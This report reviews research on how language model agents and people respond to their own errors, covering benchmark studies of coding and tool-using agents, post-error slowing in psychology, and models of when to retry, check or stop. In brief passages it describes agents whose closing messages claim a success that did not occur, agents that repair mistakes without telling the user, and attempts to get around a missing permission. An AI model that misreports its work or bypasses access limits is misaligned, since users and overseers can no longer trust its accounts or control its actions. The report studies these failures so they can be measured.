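# Do language model agents adjust their behaviour after making errors in long tasks?

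## What counts as an error, and what could an agent change after one?

A language model agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly using software tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to fix bugs in code, fill in web forms, edit spreadsheets and answer customer service requests. A long task can take dozens or hundreds of actions, and the agent will get some of them wrong. After a mistake, it may check its work more closely, try another approach or ask for help. It may also repeat the mistake, or carry on without any sign of having noticed it. Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to their own mistakes, often by measuring how speed and accuracy change just afterwards.

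### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes how the company's coding agent Codex works. The model receives a text containing the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. It responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If the model requests a command, the software around it runs the command, appends the output to the text and gives the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final message, which may be an answer, an announcement that the work is done, or a question for the user.

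The harness is the software around the model, and the context is the text the model reads before each action. A step is one turn of the loop, normally one piece of reasoning and one action, and the trajectory is the full record of a run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model that samples each action from a policy, given the goal and the trajectory so far. The model does not change during an ordinary run, so an error can affect the agent's later behaviour only through what enters the context, either as a record of the failed action or as later results affected by it.

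Harnesses usually keep that record in full. The page for *mini-swe-agent* on PyPI, the Python package index, describes a coding agent of about 100 lines with a completely linear history, in which every step adds to the messages that the model reads next. Codex also adds to the old text without rewriting it, so a mistyped command from step 3 is still there at step 30, next to its error message. But when the text approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which may leave out details of old mistakes.

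### A change of directory that fails silently

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 coding-agent runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The runs date from May 2025 onward and use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. One of these runs makes a good recurring example.

GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks. At step 2 it issued a command to find the repository and move into it. The command left the agent in a folder called /app but printed nothing, just as a successful change of directory would. The agent proceeded as if it were inside the repository, tried to set up a Git branch at step 6, and then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. At step 23 it tried to register the finished files with Git and got its first error message, which reported that the folder was not a Git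 repository.

After step 2, the context contained a command and an empty result. This was equally consistent with success and failure, so the agent did not yet have any evidence to overlook. It could have obtained some by running one more command, *pwd*, which prints the current folder.

### Errors and failures

Zhao and colleagues use "error" for a problematic step and "failure" for the final outcome of a run. Duan and colleagues follow an older usage from computer engineering, in which an error is an incorrect system state that may lead to failure. The two definitions are compatible, and for convenience this report calls both the wrong step and the wrong state errors. In the example, the wrong step was treating silence as success, and the wrong state was a session in /app.

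An error's importance is often clear only in hindsight. If the agent had run *pwd* at step 3 and tried again, the failed command would have delayed it by only a step or two. Such minor errors are common in successful runs. In the Terminal-Bench study, 71% of the 610 successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered.

Some failures do not come from anything the agent did. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents. In 26 of the 58 runs on hand-crafted systems, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the run. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

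A run can also count as a success even though its error remains. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) had agents continue from situations in which an earlier agent had just made an error. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of personal apps, the agents completed the task in 84 continuations, but the original error remained in 40 of these, sometimes as a duplicate payment. Success rates alone are therefore a poor guide to how agents handle their mistakes. The agent's closing message is also a poor guide. As Anthropic notes, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

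### From occurrence to repair

An error occurs, becomes visible, is recognised by the agent and, with luck, gets repaired. Things can go wrong at each of these points.

An error becomes visible when a result contradicts it, which for many errors doesn't happen for a long time. In one of the customer service tasks that Dokme and colleagues use, an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line receives a success message. Among the failed Terminal-Bench runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign, where there was one, at about step 16. Dating that sign takes some judgement. In the website example, the annotators put it at step 23, but at step 6 the agent had already asked Git for the name of the current branch and received an empty reply. Git normally prints a name, so a suspicious engineer might have stopped at that step.

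Recognition, as Duan and colleagues define it, is the earliest step at which the agent acknowledges the error or does something specifically aimed at correcting it. This definition is useful because it rests on behaviour, so nobody has to settle what a model "knows". Visible evidence of an error does not guarantee that an agent will recognise the error or respond to it. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs in full, and in 68 of them it found evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of those 68 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged.

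These numbers exaggerate how often agents ignore evidence in general, because they leave out runs where the agent used the evidence and succeeded. The Terminal-Bench study allows a fairer comparison. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). The agents responded to at least one signal, while there was still time, in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. The presence of a signal clearly does not explain that gap, though harder tasks may account for part of it.

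An agent repairs an error when its later actions remove the error or its effects. After step 23, repair would have required the agent to move the pages it had written as well as change into the right folder. Repairs are often incomplete. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agents operating desktop software continued from their own earlier failures. They often identified a problem but left the affected files or records unchanged, or fixed only some of the consequences.

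Some errors cannot be repaired. Before testing any agent, Dokme and colleagues investigated whether each of their 129 errors could be fixed. They carried out a working fix for 57, proved from the software's code that 15 could not be fixed, and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. An agent that fails to fix one of the 15 unfixable errors has not shown poor recovery, although it could still tell the user what happened.

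The Terminal-Bench study defines a related term, "lock-in", as the point after which the agent made no successful correction. Recovery may still be possible after that point. In the website run, lock-in occurred at step 6, but the agent could still have checked its location at step 10 and moved a few files.

Agents do not always recognise an error before recovering from it. In a typical sequence from the data of Duan and colleagues, an agent searching for flights selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, types the airport code there at step 4, identifies the problem at step 5 and reopens the airline's site at step 8. But 172 of the 725 errors from which agents recovered had no identifiable point of recognition. In one example, an agent keeps switching between two product pages although it already has all the information it needs, then chooses the right product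 without ever identifying the problem. Counting only explicit admissions of error would miss such cases.

### What the agent could change

After receiving the message that /app is not a Git repository, the agent in the example could write out more reasoning before its next command, the nearest thing an agent has to a person slowing down. It could check more, by printing the current folder immediately and after each later change of directory. It could correct the action by finding the right path, moving the pages there and registering them again. If that kept failing, it could change strategy and refer to every file by its full path, so that the current folder no longer mattered. It could also stop and report the problem to the user, or ask where the repository is.

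An agent can show one of these responses without the others. It may reason at length and then issue the same command again, or fix the damage and never mention it. Dokme and colleagues therefore score separately whether an agent corrects the error, finishes the task and, where there is a user, tells that user about the mistake.

The harness can also make a sensible response useless. The example came from a harness with a lasting terminal session, where a corrected change of directory would have stayed in effect. In mini-swe-agent, every command runs independently, so even a correct change of directory no longer applies at the next step. An agent that blames a mistyped path and retypes it more carefully will keep failing. It has to put the change of directory and the command that depends on it on the same line.

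A post-error adjustment is a change in speed, accuracy, checking or strategy that an error causes. A change can also follow an error without being caused by it. For example, a coding agent tends to run more tests towards the end of a task whether or not anything has gone wrong.

### Why recovery matters more in long tasks

The effect of errors on long tasks is easiest to see in a simple model. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assume that an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, that errors are independent of one another, and that the agent never corrects any, so that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t. Setting this equal to a success rate s and solving for t gives the length of task that the agent completes with that probability:

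t = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps (ln(0.5) / ln(0.99)). Its chance of completing a 200-step task is 13%.

If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, a step ruins the task only when the agent makes an error and does not repair it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − r). The chance of completing t steps becomes [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^t. With p still at 0.99 and half of all errors repaired, each step has a 99.5% chance of not ruining the task, and the task length the agent completes half the time doubles to about 138 steps.

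| Share of errors repaired | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 37% |
| Half | 138 | 61% |
| Three quarters | 277 | 78% |
| Nine tenths | 693 | 90% |

In this model, an agent that repairs half of its errors does as well as one that makes half as many. The gains also grow as recovery improves. An agent that goes from repairing half of its errors to repairing nine tenths can handle tasks five times as long.

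In the table, each repair fully fixes the error and takes no extra steps. Repairs may add few steps where errors are rare, since successful recoveries on Terminal-Bench took a median of five steps. But Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. The model behind the table also counts every unrepaired error as fatal, which is too strict, as the duplicate payments in AppWorld show.

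The assumptions of independence and a constant rate are more doubtful. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of the same model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need for the task. The model fitted data from the research organisation METR reasonably well, and Ord took this as a hint that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. In February 2026, Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, has since proved that curves of success against task length are not enough to determine whether the risk of failure rises or falls within a task.

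The same caution applies to *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), where a formula of the p^t type fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. A good fit to overall success rates doesn't show how errors follow one another within a run. Counting errors step by step is more informative. In the reasoning traces in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), an error was 2.87 times as likely straight after another error as after a correct step. For a given average error rate, this clustering leaves more runs free of errors than the formula predicts, but makes further errors more likely in a run that has already gone wrong.

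## What do people do after making a mistake?

Psychologists usually study how people respond to errors using tasks in which each choice takes about half a second. A participant presses one of two keys depending on what appears on a screen, and does this several hundred times. Almost anyone would choose correctly given enough time, but the experimenter tells participants to respond quickly, so they make mistakes. The experimenter then compares what people do immediately after a mistake with what they do immediately after a correct response.

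A common version is the flanker task. Van der Borght, Schevernels and colleagues (2016), in *Errors Disrupt Subsequent Early Attentional Processes*, flashed a row of letters on a screen for a tenth of a second and asked people to respond only to the middle one. In flanker tasks, the letters on either side sometimes call for a different response from the middle one. This makes people slower and less accurate, an effect psychologists call interference. In this study, participants responded correctly 80% of the time, and their correct responses took 589 milliseconds on average.

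### Slowing, accuracy and awareness

People respond more slowly just after an error. Rabbitt first described this post-error slowing in the 1960s (Kirschner, Humann and colleagues, 2020, *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*). The effect is usually small. Pfister and Foerster (2021) re-analysed two large datasets in *How to measure post-error slowing*, one from a flanker task and one from a task in which people decided whether strings of letters were real words. In both, responses were about 25 milliseconds slower after an error than after a correct answer.

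The findings on accuracy are less consistent. Laming reported that people were more accurate after an error. Rabbitt and Rodgers, and many others since, found accuracy unchanged or lower, especially when the next stimulus came quickly.

Errors can also change what people pay attention to. If there is enough time before the next stimulus, distracting letters often interfere less after an error than after a correct response. According to *Errors and Action Monitoring* (2020), this reduction is largest when the distractors usually agree with the right answer, and disappears when they usually conflict with it. In *Rapid adaptive adjustments of selective attention following errors*, Steinhauser and Andersen (2019) measured brain responses to the relevant part of the display. When those responses rose strongly after an error, conflicting distractors no longer had a significant effect on the error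 rate. Slowing down after an error appeared to be unrelated to this change in attention.

The evidence is mixed on whether people adjust only after errors they notice. Kirschner and colleagues had 63 people judge whether numbers were above or below 55 while watching for a few special cases. After every response, participants indicated whether they thought it was right. They made errors on about 13% of trials and noticed 58% of those errors. They slowed by 11.5 milliseconds after errors they noticed, but did not reliably slow after the others. Accuracy didn't reliably improve after either kind of error, and interference grew after noticed errors. By contrast, *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* (2026) used a slower task involving inference and found similar slowing after noticed and unnoticed errors.

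### Why people slow down

The traditional explanation is that people become more careful. In conflict-monitoring theory (Botvinick and colleagues, 2001), an error leaves both the wrong response and the right one active at once. The brain detects this conflict and requires more evidence before the next response. *Post-error slowing in sequential action* (Ruitenberg, Abrahamse and colleagues, 2014) points out that the theory predicts people will be both slower and more accurate after an error.

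Brain imaging gives the theory some support. *Posterior medial frontal cortex activity predicts post-error adaptations* (2011) linked activity in a region thought to monitor performance to later adjustments in visual and motor areas. The evidence from electrical recordings is weaker. Within about a tenth of a second of a wrong key press, the voltage over the top of the head dips. If this dip, called the error-related negativity, triggered caution, a larger one should lead to more slowing on the next trial. Kirschner and colleagues found no such link from trial to trial, although people with a stronger signal after errors they noticed tended to slow down more. *Single‐Trial Relationships Between the Error‐Related Negativity, Pe, Error‐Related Pupillary Dilation Response* (2026) reports the same two results. The correlation across people could therefore reflect some other difference between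 them.

Notebaert, Houtman and colleagues (2009) proposed that people slow down after errors because errors are rare in most experiments, and any rare event may draw attention away from the task. To separate the effect of errors from the effect of rarity, they continually adjusted the difficulty of a colour task so that people got 75%, 55% or 35% of their answers right. People slowed down after errors when errors were rare, and after correct answers when those were rare. Extra caution cannot explain slowing down after a correct answer, which gives a person no reason to be more careful. Notebaert calls this explanation the orienting account, after the reflex of turning towards something unexpected.

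Other findings fit this explanation. Pfister and Foerster note that people also slow down after unforeseen events, including errors they see someone else make. In *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (2025), participants made wrong movements on 69% of trials in one experiment and 76% in another, and they did not slow down after errors.

Jentzsch and Dudschig (2009) proposed a third explanation, the bottleneck account, in which processing an error uses mental capacity that the next choice also needs. It predicts that people will be briefly slower and less accurate, until they finish processing the error. A related idea is that the cause of the error, such as a lapse of attention, may still be present on the next trial.

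These accounts make different predictions about accuracy, but accuracy after an error is hard to interpret. Van der Borght and colleagues explain that measuring it means counting double errors, which can have many causes. Someone who has mixed up the keys, for example, will make several errors in a row, whatever effect the first one had. To avoid this problem, they followed each flanker trial with an unrelated shape-identification task. One shape appeared 80% of the time and the other 20%. People identified the common shape almost perfectly whether or not they had just made an error. With the rare shape, they were right 66% of the time after a flanker error and 75% of the time after a correct flanker response. Both the orienting and bottleneck accounts predict this kind of drop in performance on a different task after an error.

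Many researchers now combine the accounts. In one version, from *Errors and Action Monitoring*, an error first distracts people, which makes their next response slower and less accurate. If enough time passes before the next stimulus, they deliberately become more careful, which makes them slower but more accurate. This would explain why experiments with short gaps tend to find lower accuracy after errors. Training may also reduce the early impairment. In *Post-error adjustments depend causally on executive attention* (2022), both groups of participants were less accurate after errors before attention training, but one group no longer showed this drop afterwards.

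The size of the penalty also matters. In *Post-error Slowing Reflects the Joint Impact of Adaptive and Maladaptive Processes*, Fievez, Derosiere and colleagues (2022) had 43 people watch tokens jump one by one into two circles and guess, as early as they dared, which circle would end up with more. A wrong guess cost 4 cents on one day and 14 cents on another. People slowed down significantly after errors only on the 4-cent day, and their accuracy improved in only one type of trial. This doesn't fit the orienting account well, which predicts more slowing on the 14-cent day because errors were rarer then.

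### Why slowing alone proves little

The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions, treats a choice between two options as the gradual collection of noisy evidence. A running total of the evidence starts midway between two boundaries, one for each answer. It moves towards the correct boundary at an average rate called the drift, while noise pushes it back and forth. The person gives the answer whose boundary the total reaches first. The model represents caution as a wider distance between the boundaries, because the person then needs more evidence before answering. A higher drift means that the person extracts useful evidence faster.

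With noise set to 1, a distance a between the boundaries and a drift v, the formulas are:

probability correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × (1 − e^(−av)) / (1 + e^(−av))

Suppose a person normally has a boundary distance of 2 and a drift of 1. The table shows what different changes after an error would do.

| State after the error | Boundary distance | Drift | Correct | Mean decision time |
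|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| More caution | 2.5 | 1 | 92% | 1.06 |
| Poorer processing | 2 | 0.7 | 80% | 0.86 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.8 | 88% | 1.19 |

More caution and poorer processing of the evidence both make a person slower, so an experimenter who measured only speed could not tell them apart. Measuring accuracy can help because only caution raises it, but accuracy can mislead too. In the last row, the person has become more careful but is also processing the evidence less well, and the two effects cancel out, leaving accuracy the same as before the error.

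In practice, people may do something close to what the last row describes. *The Sustained Influence of an Error on Future Decision-Making* (Schiffler, Bengtsson and Lundqvist, 2017) analysed data from 5,814 visitors to an art exhibition in Stockholm, who looked at six faces and decided whether one had a different expression from the rest. After an error, they took about 450 milliseconds longer over the next choice and got 85.8% right, compared with 92.6% after a correct response.

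When Schiffler and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model, the boundary distance rose from 2.87 after correct responses to 3.22 after errors, while drift fell from 0.72 to 0.60. The visitors seemed to become both more cautious and less efficient. The boundary distance stayed above normal for all five trials that the researchers examined after an error. From the second trial onwards, drift was higher than after correct responses, and accuracy was back to normal by then.

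This fits the combined account well, but each visitor made fewer than two usable errors on average, so the researchers had to fit the model to the whole group. People who are bad at the task make more errors, so they contribute more of the trials that follow errors. This could make drift after an error look lower than it is for any one person. Fits for individuals mostly pointed in the same direction, but they were unreliable.

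### What happens when people cannot slow down

Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, ran four experiments, with about 175 participants in total, that prevented people from slowing down after an error. Each trial lasted two seconds, and participants had to press one of four keys just as a bar on the screen finished filling. The symbol or colour indicating which key to press appeared at a random moment in the trial, so they had anywhere from almost no time to nearly two seconds to work out the answer. To rule out slowing, the analysis included only responses within a tenth of a second of the deadline.

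People were often guessing when they had less than half a second to prepare, and in three of the four experiments a previous error made no clear difference to their accuracy. When they had more than a second, they were less accurate after an error than after a correct response. This effect was clear in the first three experiments and slightly less certain in the fourth.

The researchers then used a simple model to work out what had changed. Let F(t) be the probability that a person has worked out the response after t seconds with the stimulus. Then:

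probability correct = [1 − F(t)] × α + F(t) × β

Here α is the chance of guessing right, and β is the chance that a person who has had enough time presses the right key. If errors slowed thinking, F(t) would rise later, and people would catch up when they had more time. If errors caused more slips, β would fall and extra time would not help. In the fits, β fell in all four experiments, while the time people needed, about half a second, changed little or not at all.

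| Experiment | Pause between trials | β after a correct response | β after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1 second | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 3 | None | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 2 seconds | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The drop was largest with no pause, as expected if the impairment wears off. But it persisted after two seconds, which is longer than a brief distraction or bottleneck should last. Slowing down in ordinary experiments may therefore be a way of coping with this impairment, though Adkins and colleagues acknowledge that the slowing and the impairment could be independent effects of an error.

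People also tended to repeat the mistake. When they pressed a wrong key despite having had more than a second to prepare, it was more often the same key as on the previous trial if that trial had been an error. The estimated odds of such a repeat were between 2.4 and 5.6 times the odds after a correct response. This rules out that people got the next answer wrong because they were avoiding the key they had just pressed by mistake.

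When people followed an error with a correct response, there was little sign of the error's effect on the next trial, apart from a small effect in the fourth experiment. In two of the experiments, performance was worse after two errors in a row than after one.

The drops in β are small, mostly one or two percentage points, and their cause is not certain. During the main task, participants received feedback only on their timing, not on whether they had pressed the right key. A person who misremembered which key went with a symbol would therefore keep making the same error whenever that symbol came up. Adkins and colleagues mention faulty memory of the rules as one possible source of slips. A lapse of attention lasting several trials could also produce clusters of errors, even if no error affected the next response. However, badly timed responses were no more common around wrong key presses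 than elsewhere, which is evidence against such lapses.

### People speed up before errors

The slowing is also hard to measure accurately. The traditional method subtracts the average response time after correct answers from the average after errors. This can mislead if a person's speed changes during the session. For example, someone who is slow and error-prone while learning the task will make many errors early on, so they will seem to slow down after errors even if errors don't affect their speed.

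In 2012, Dutilh and colleagues suggested comparing the response just after each error with the response just before it. The two are only moments apart, so gradual changes in speed should affect both equally. But Pfister and Foerster show that people tend to speed up just before they make an error, so this comparison overstates how much they slow down afterwards.

In the flanker data, people slowed down after errors by 25.5 milliseconds according to the traditional method and 37.2 milliseconds according to the newer one. The difference of 11.7 milliseconds came from people speeding up before errors. In the word task, where they sped up less, the estimates were 24.6 and 29.3 milliseconds. Some of the slowing after an error would have happened anyway. Even when every response was correct, a response had about a 70% chance of being slower than the one before it if the previous two had each been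 faster than the last.

Pfister and Foerster recommend looking at several responses before and after an error. They suggest taking the baseline from far enough away to avoid the speeding that occurs just before errors, for instance four trials earlier. In both datasets, response times four trials before and after errors were within a millisecond of the overall average, so the traditional method had worked well.

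People don't always speed up before making an error. *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* found almost no pre-error speeding, and errors in its task took longer than correct responses. People probably made those errors because the questions were hard, whereas in a flanker task they make errors largely because they rush.

Errors may come in clusters because each error causes the next or because a temporary lapse causes them all. Comparing accuracy before and after an error cannot distinguish these explanations, since accuracy would be low on both sides of the error in either case. Adkins and colleagues could not fully separate the two, and either could also explain why errors cluster in language models' reasoning traces.

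### Beyond the next response

Real tasks usually involve sequences of connected actions. Ruitenberg and colleagues analysed data from 72 people who had practised fixed sequences of three or six key presses. After an error in one sequence, people performed the whole of the next one more slowly, by about 91 milliseconds per key in the short sequences and 102 in the long ones. In the long sequences, the first key was 236 milliseconds slower and the others about 76 each. People have to choose and prepare the right sequence at the first key, but the slowing continued after it.

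Whether slowing helped depended on age. Adults aged 18 to 28 performed 98% of short sequences correctly after an error and 96% after a correct sequence, and people in their fifties and early sixties also improved slightly. People aged 75 to 88 slowed down the most in the short sequences, but in the first half of the experiment their accuracy fell from 92% to 80% after an error. These percentages are based on few cases because many participants made only a few errors. Children also seem to recover less well than young adults. In *Individual Differences in Error‐Related Brain Activity and Post‐Error Slowing in Children* (2026), adults' errors were mostly isolated, while children more often made several in a row.

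When people manage several tasks, focusing on a failed one can lead them to neglect the others. *Examining post-error performance in a complex multitasking environment* (Lewis and Gutzwiller, 2023) gives the example of Eastern Airlines Flight 401. The crew became so absorbed in a faulty display light that they did not notice the autopilot had switched off, and the aircraft crashed.

In a controlled experiment, 33 engineering students used a simulation with four tasks running at once. In one task, they had to set a radio to a given frequency before time ran out. The program shortened the time limit after each success and lengthened it after each failure, so the students missed about half of the deadlines. Shortly afterwards, a new radio request appeared together with a warning light that they had three seconds to click.

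When warning lights appeared a quarter of a second after the deadline for a radio task, students missed 36% of them if they had just failed the task and 21% if they had succeeded. When the lights appeared after one second, students missed 19% and 7%. After two or three seconds, there was no reliable difference between the groups. Students who had failed also kept clicking on the radio panel, an average of 2.2 times compared with 0.25 for those who had succeeded. Lewis and Gutzwiller take this as early evidence that errors cause a kind of tunnel vision. Some of the clicks may have a simpler explanation, since students who ran out of time were probably still entering the frequency when the deadline passed.

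Psychologists call persisting with a failed approach perseveration, which is a different problem from being distracted by a failure. The best-known test for it is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the participant matches cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. The examiner never explains the matching rule and says only whether each match is right or wrong. After the participant has used a rule correctly several times in a row, for example by matching colours, the examiner changes it without warning.

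The first error after the change is unavoidable, because the participant can't yet know that the rule is different. If the participant keeps matching by colour after hearing that this is wrong, the examiner counts those matches as perseverative errors. Most healthy adults soon try something else, but people with damage to the frontal lobes often continue with the old rule. Psychologists use the test to measure how flexibly people change strategy, and researchers have since given versions of it to language models.

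A person who presses the wrong key in a flanker task already knows the rule and needs to apply it more carefully. In this test, more care doesn't help once the rule has changed. Someone who keeps matching by colour could do so perfectly and still be wrong every time, so the only useful response is to look for another rule.

Early success may make it harder for people to change course after a mistake. Zhang and He (2026), in *Confidence Freeze*, had 99 people choose repeatedly between two options, one of which paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. The options swapped roles four times without warning. One group had first practised with a 90% success rate and the other with 60%. After the first swap, the group with the easier practice took an average of 3.2 losses in a row before switching, compared with 1.8 for the other group. People in the easier-practice group also more often reported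 a large drop in confidence but kept making the same choice. In a later experiment, prompting people to pause and think about their strategy cut the average run of losses from 3.4 to 2.3.

Zhang and He call this persistence "lock-in", but people did eventually switch, so the term means something different here than in the Terminal-Bench study. The results need confirmation because the preprint still has placeholders for some of the statistics, and it gives a run of 6.2 losses in the abstract but 3.2 in the results section.

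### From seconds to hours

The most obvious limit of this research is its short time scale. In the multitasking study, people missed more warning lights after a failure, but the increase was no longer detectable after two seconds. In the experiments with forced timing, a single correct response usually ended the impairment. Effects this brief could matter to a pilot with several alarms going off, but they can hardly explain what someone does an hour after a mistake. Longer effects may exist, but most of these experiments weren't designed to find them. Schiffler and colleagues, for instance, found more caution in all five of the trials they examined after an error.

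The errors also differ in kind. A wrong key press in a flanker task does not affect the letters that appear next, and there is nothing to repair. When GPT-5 built its website in the wrong folder, every page it wrote gave it more to fix. Being more careful about the content of the pages would not have helped, because it needed to question an assumption it had made 21 steps earlier. Card sorting is a closer comparison, since each error is evidence that the participant has the wrong idea about the task. But the examiner announces every error immediately, whereas an agent may get no sign of one for a long time.

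There is little reason to expect the effects of errors measured in people to have the same size or duration in long tasks, whether a person or an agent is doing them. The methods used to study those effects carry over better. A slower response is not evidence of more care unless accuracy also improves. A change after errors may be a response to any rare event, so a useful comparison is with what follows rare successes. Errors also tend to happen when conditions are already bad, which makes it hard to tell their effects from their causes. An experimenter can write an error into an agent's context at a chosen moment, which is rarely possible with people without also changing the task.

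## How should an agent respond to an error, and how can the response be measured?

Being more careful helps with some errors but not others, so an agent's response should be judged by whether it suits the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) examines how the presentation of tool errors affects a model's next action, and sorts failed calls by the action that would fix them.

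If a request for data returns the code 503, which means that the service is temporarily unavailable, the agent should send the same request again. If an editing tool rejects a call because a required field is empty, the agent should fill in the field. If a service returns the code 403 because access requires a token that the agent doesn't have, rewording the request won't help, and the agent should stop and tell the user.

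Other errors are ambiguous. "File not found" may mean that the agent mistyped a path, that an earlier step never created the file, or that the agent has misunderstood the project. The message GPT-5 received at step 23 of the website task was also ambiguous, because the problem could have been either the folder or the repository. The right response is to find the cause, which GPT-5 could have done by running *pwd*.

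| Error | Example | Right response | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault | Service unavailable | Repeat the call, if that is safe | Abandoning a tool that works |
| Wrong argument | Empty required field | Correct the argument | Repeating the call unchanged |
| Missing permission | Access requires a token | Stop and tell the user | Trying to get around the restriction |
| Ambiguous error | File not found | Diagnose the cause | Acting on the first guess |
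| Silent fault | A shop's stock count is negative | Check the value another way | Using the value |

The last row comes from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, ToolMaze, includes tools that return well-formed but wrong data, so the agent has to detect the fault before it can choose a response.

Even a retry needs care because, as Woo and colleagues point out, a timeout does not prove that an operation failed. If a payment went through and only the confirmation was lost, repeating the call would make the payment twice, so the agent should check the account first.

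An agent should stop only when it has no acceptable way forward. *AgentAbstain* (2026) treats stopping as right only if no other tool or order of steps could safely replace the one that failed. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this measurable by marking the step at which a coding agent has enough evidence that it needs outside help. For a missing software package, that evidence is an error on loading it and a failed attempt to install or download it. An agent that stops before the marked step has given up too soon, and one that continues after it is persisting too long. Some obstacles call for a partial stop. If the agent can fix the bug but cannot read the test files, it should save the fix and report that it is untested.

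Choosing the right response seems to matter more than a general tendency to retry or switch. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, gave twelve models 1,106 tasks that could still be solved despite faulty tools. After the first failed call, the models retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of runs, but retry rates had little relation to accuracy. The most accurate model (51% accuracy) and GPT-4o (36%) both retried often.

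Tian and colleagues then gave five models extra help on 200 of the tasks after the models had failed. A short description of the fault raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while ten more rounds of interaction without the description raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. This suggests that the models could often repair a fault once it had been described to them. The comparison may overstate the importance of diagnosis, because a description of a fault can also hint at the remedy.

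In *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), whether retrying helps depends on the fault. Agents had to work out what 28 tools with meaningless names did. In one condition, 15% of valid calls timed out at random, so a retry made sense. In another, a quarter of the names moved to different tools between tasks, so repeating an old call did not make sense. Claude Sonnet 5 retried immediately after 71.8% of the random timeouts, and GPT-OSS 20B never did. But a high retry rate was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. With random timeouts, Gemini 3.5 Flash retried immediately only 12.9% of the time and completed 17 of 20 episodes, while GPT-5.4 retried 47.3% of the time and completed one.

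### When a check is worth its cost

Whether an agent should check more after an error depends on how much the error raises the risk of another. The numbers in the following calculation are only an illustration. Suppose that a check catches 60% of errors and that each error it misses costs 50 steps of wasted work. Then:

steps saved by a check = risk of an error × 0.6 × 50

A check saves an average of 0.6 steps when the risk of an error is 2%, and 2.4 steps when the risk is 8%. If the check takes one step, it saves more steps than it takes only when the risk is above 3.3%. In this case, an agent should skip the check while all is going well and add it once an error has raised the risk to 8%.

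A smaller increase would also be enough. In the reasoning traces described earlier, the increase after an error was 2.87-fold. That would raise a 2% risk to 5.7%, and a check would then save about 1.7 steps.

Whether an agent should check its work depends as much on the harm a missed error would do as on how likely an error is. If a missed error adds 200 steps of work, or does equivalent financial or other damage, a check saves the equivalent of 2.4 steps on average even at a 2% risk of error. An agent should therefore check before sending a payment, whether or not it has recently made a mistake.

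The catch rate can also fall when a check relies on the same mistaken belief that caused the error. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it is inside a repository may write a check that assumes it is. If the check catches only 20% of errors, it saves 0.8 steps at an 8% risk and isn't worth running. The agent would do better to design a different check than to run the same one more often.

### When failures count against a strategy

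A second illustration concerns when to abandon an approach. Suppose an agent is initially 70% sure that its approach is sound. A sound approach works on half of all tries, and an unsound one never works. After n failures, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that the approach is sound = (0.7 × 0.5^n) / (0.7 × 0.5^n + 0.3)

| Failures so far | Probability that the approach is sound | Chance that the next try works |
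|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 35% |
| 1 | 54% | 27% |
| 2 | 37% | 18% |
| 3 | 23% | 11% |

One failure is a poor reason to give up on an approach, because even sound approaches fail half the time. The next step depends on the agent's alternatives. If it has another approach that it thinks is 40% likely to be sound, and that would also work half the time if sound, the first try at that approach has a 20% chance of working. In that case, the agent should try its original approach once more and switch if that fails.

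The calculation assumes that each try is a new test. A deterministic tool always returns the same result for the same input in the same state. If a call to such a tool has failed and nothing has changed since, an identical call will fail whether or not the approach is sound, so the probability stays at 54% however many times the agent repeats the call. To learn anything, the agent has to change the call, change the state or look at something else. Running the same test again after editing the code is fine because the state has changed.

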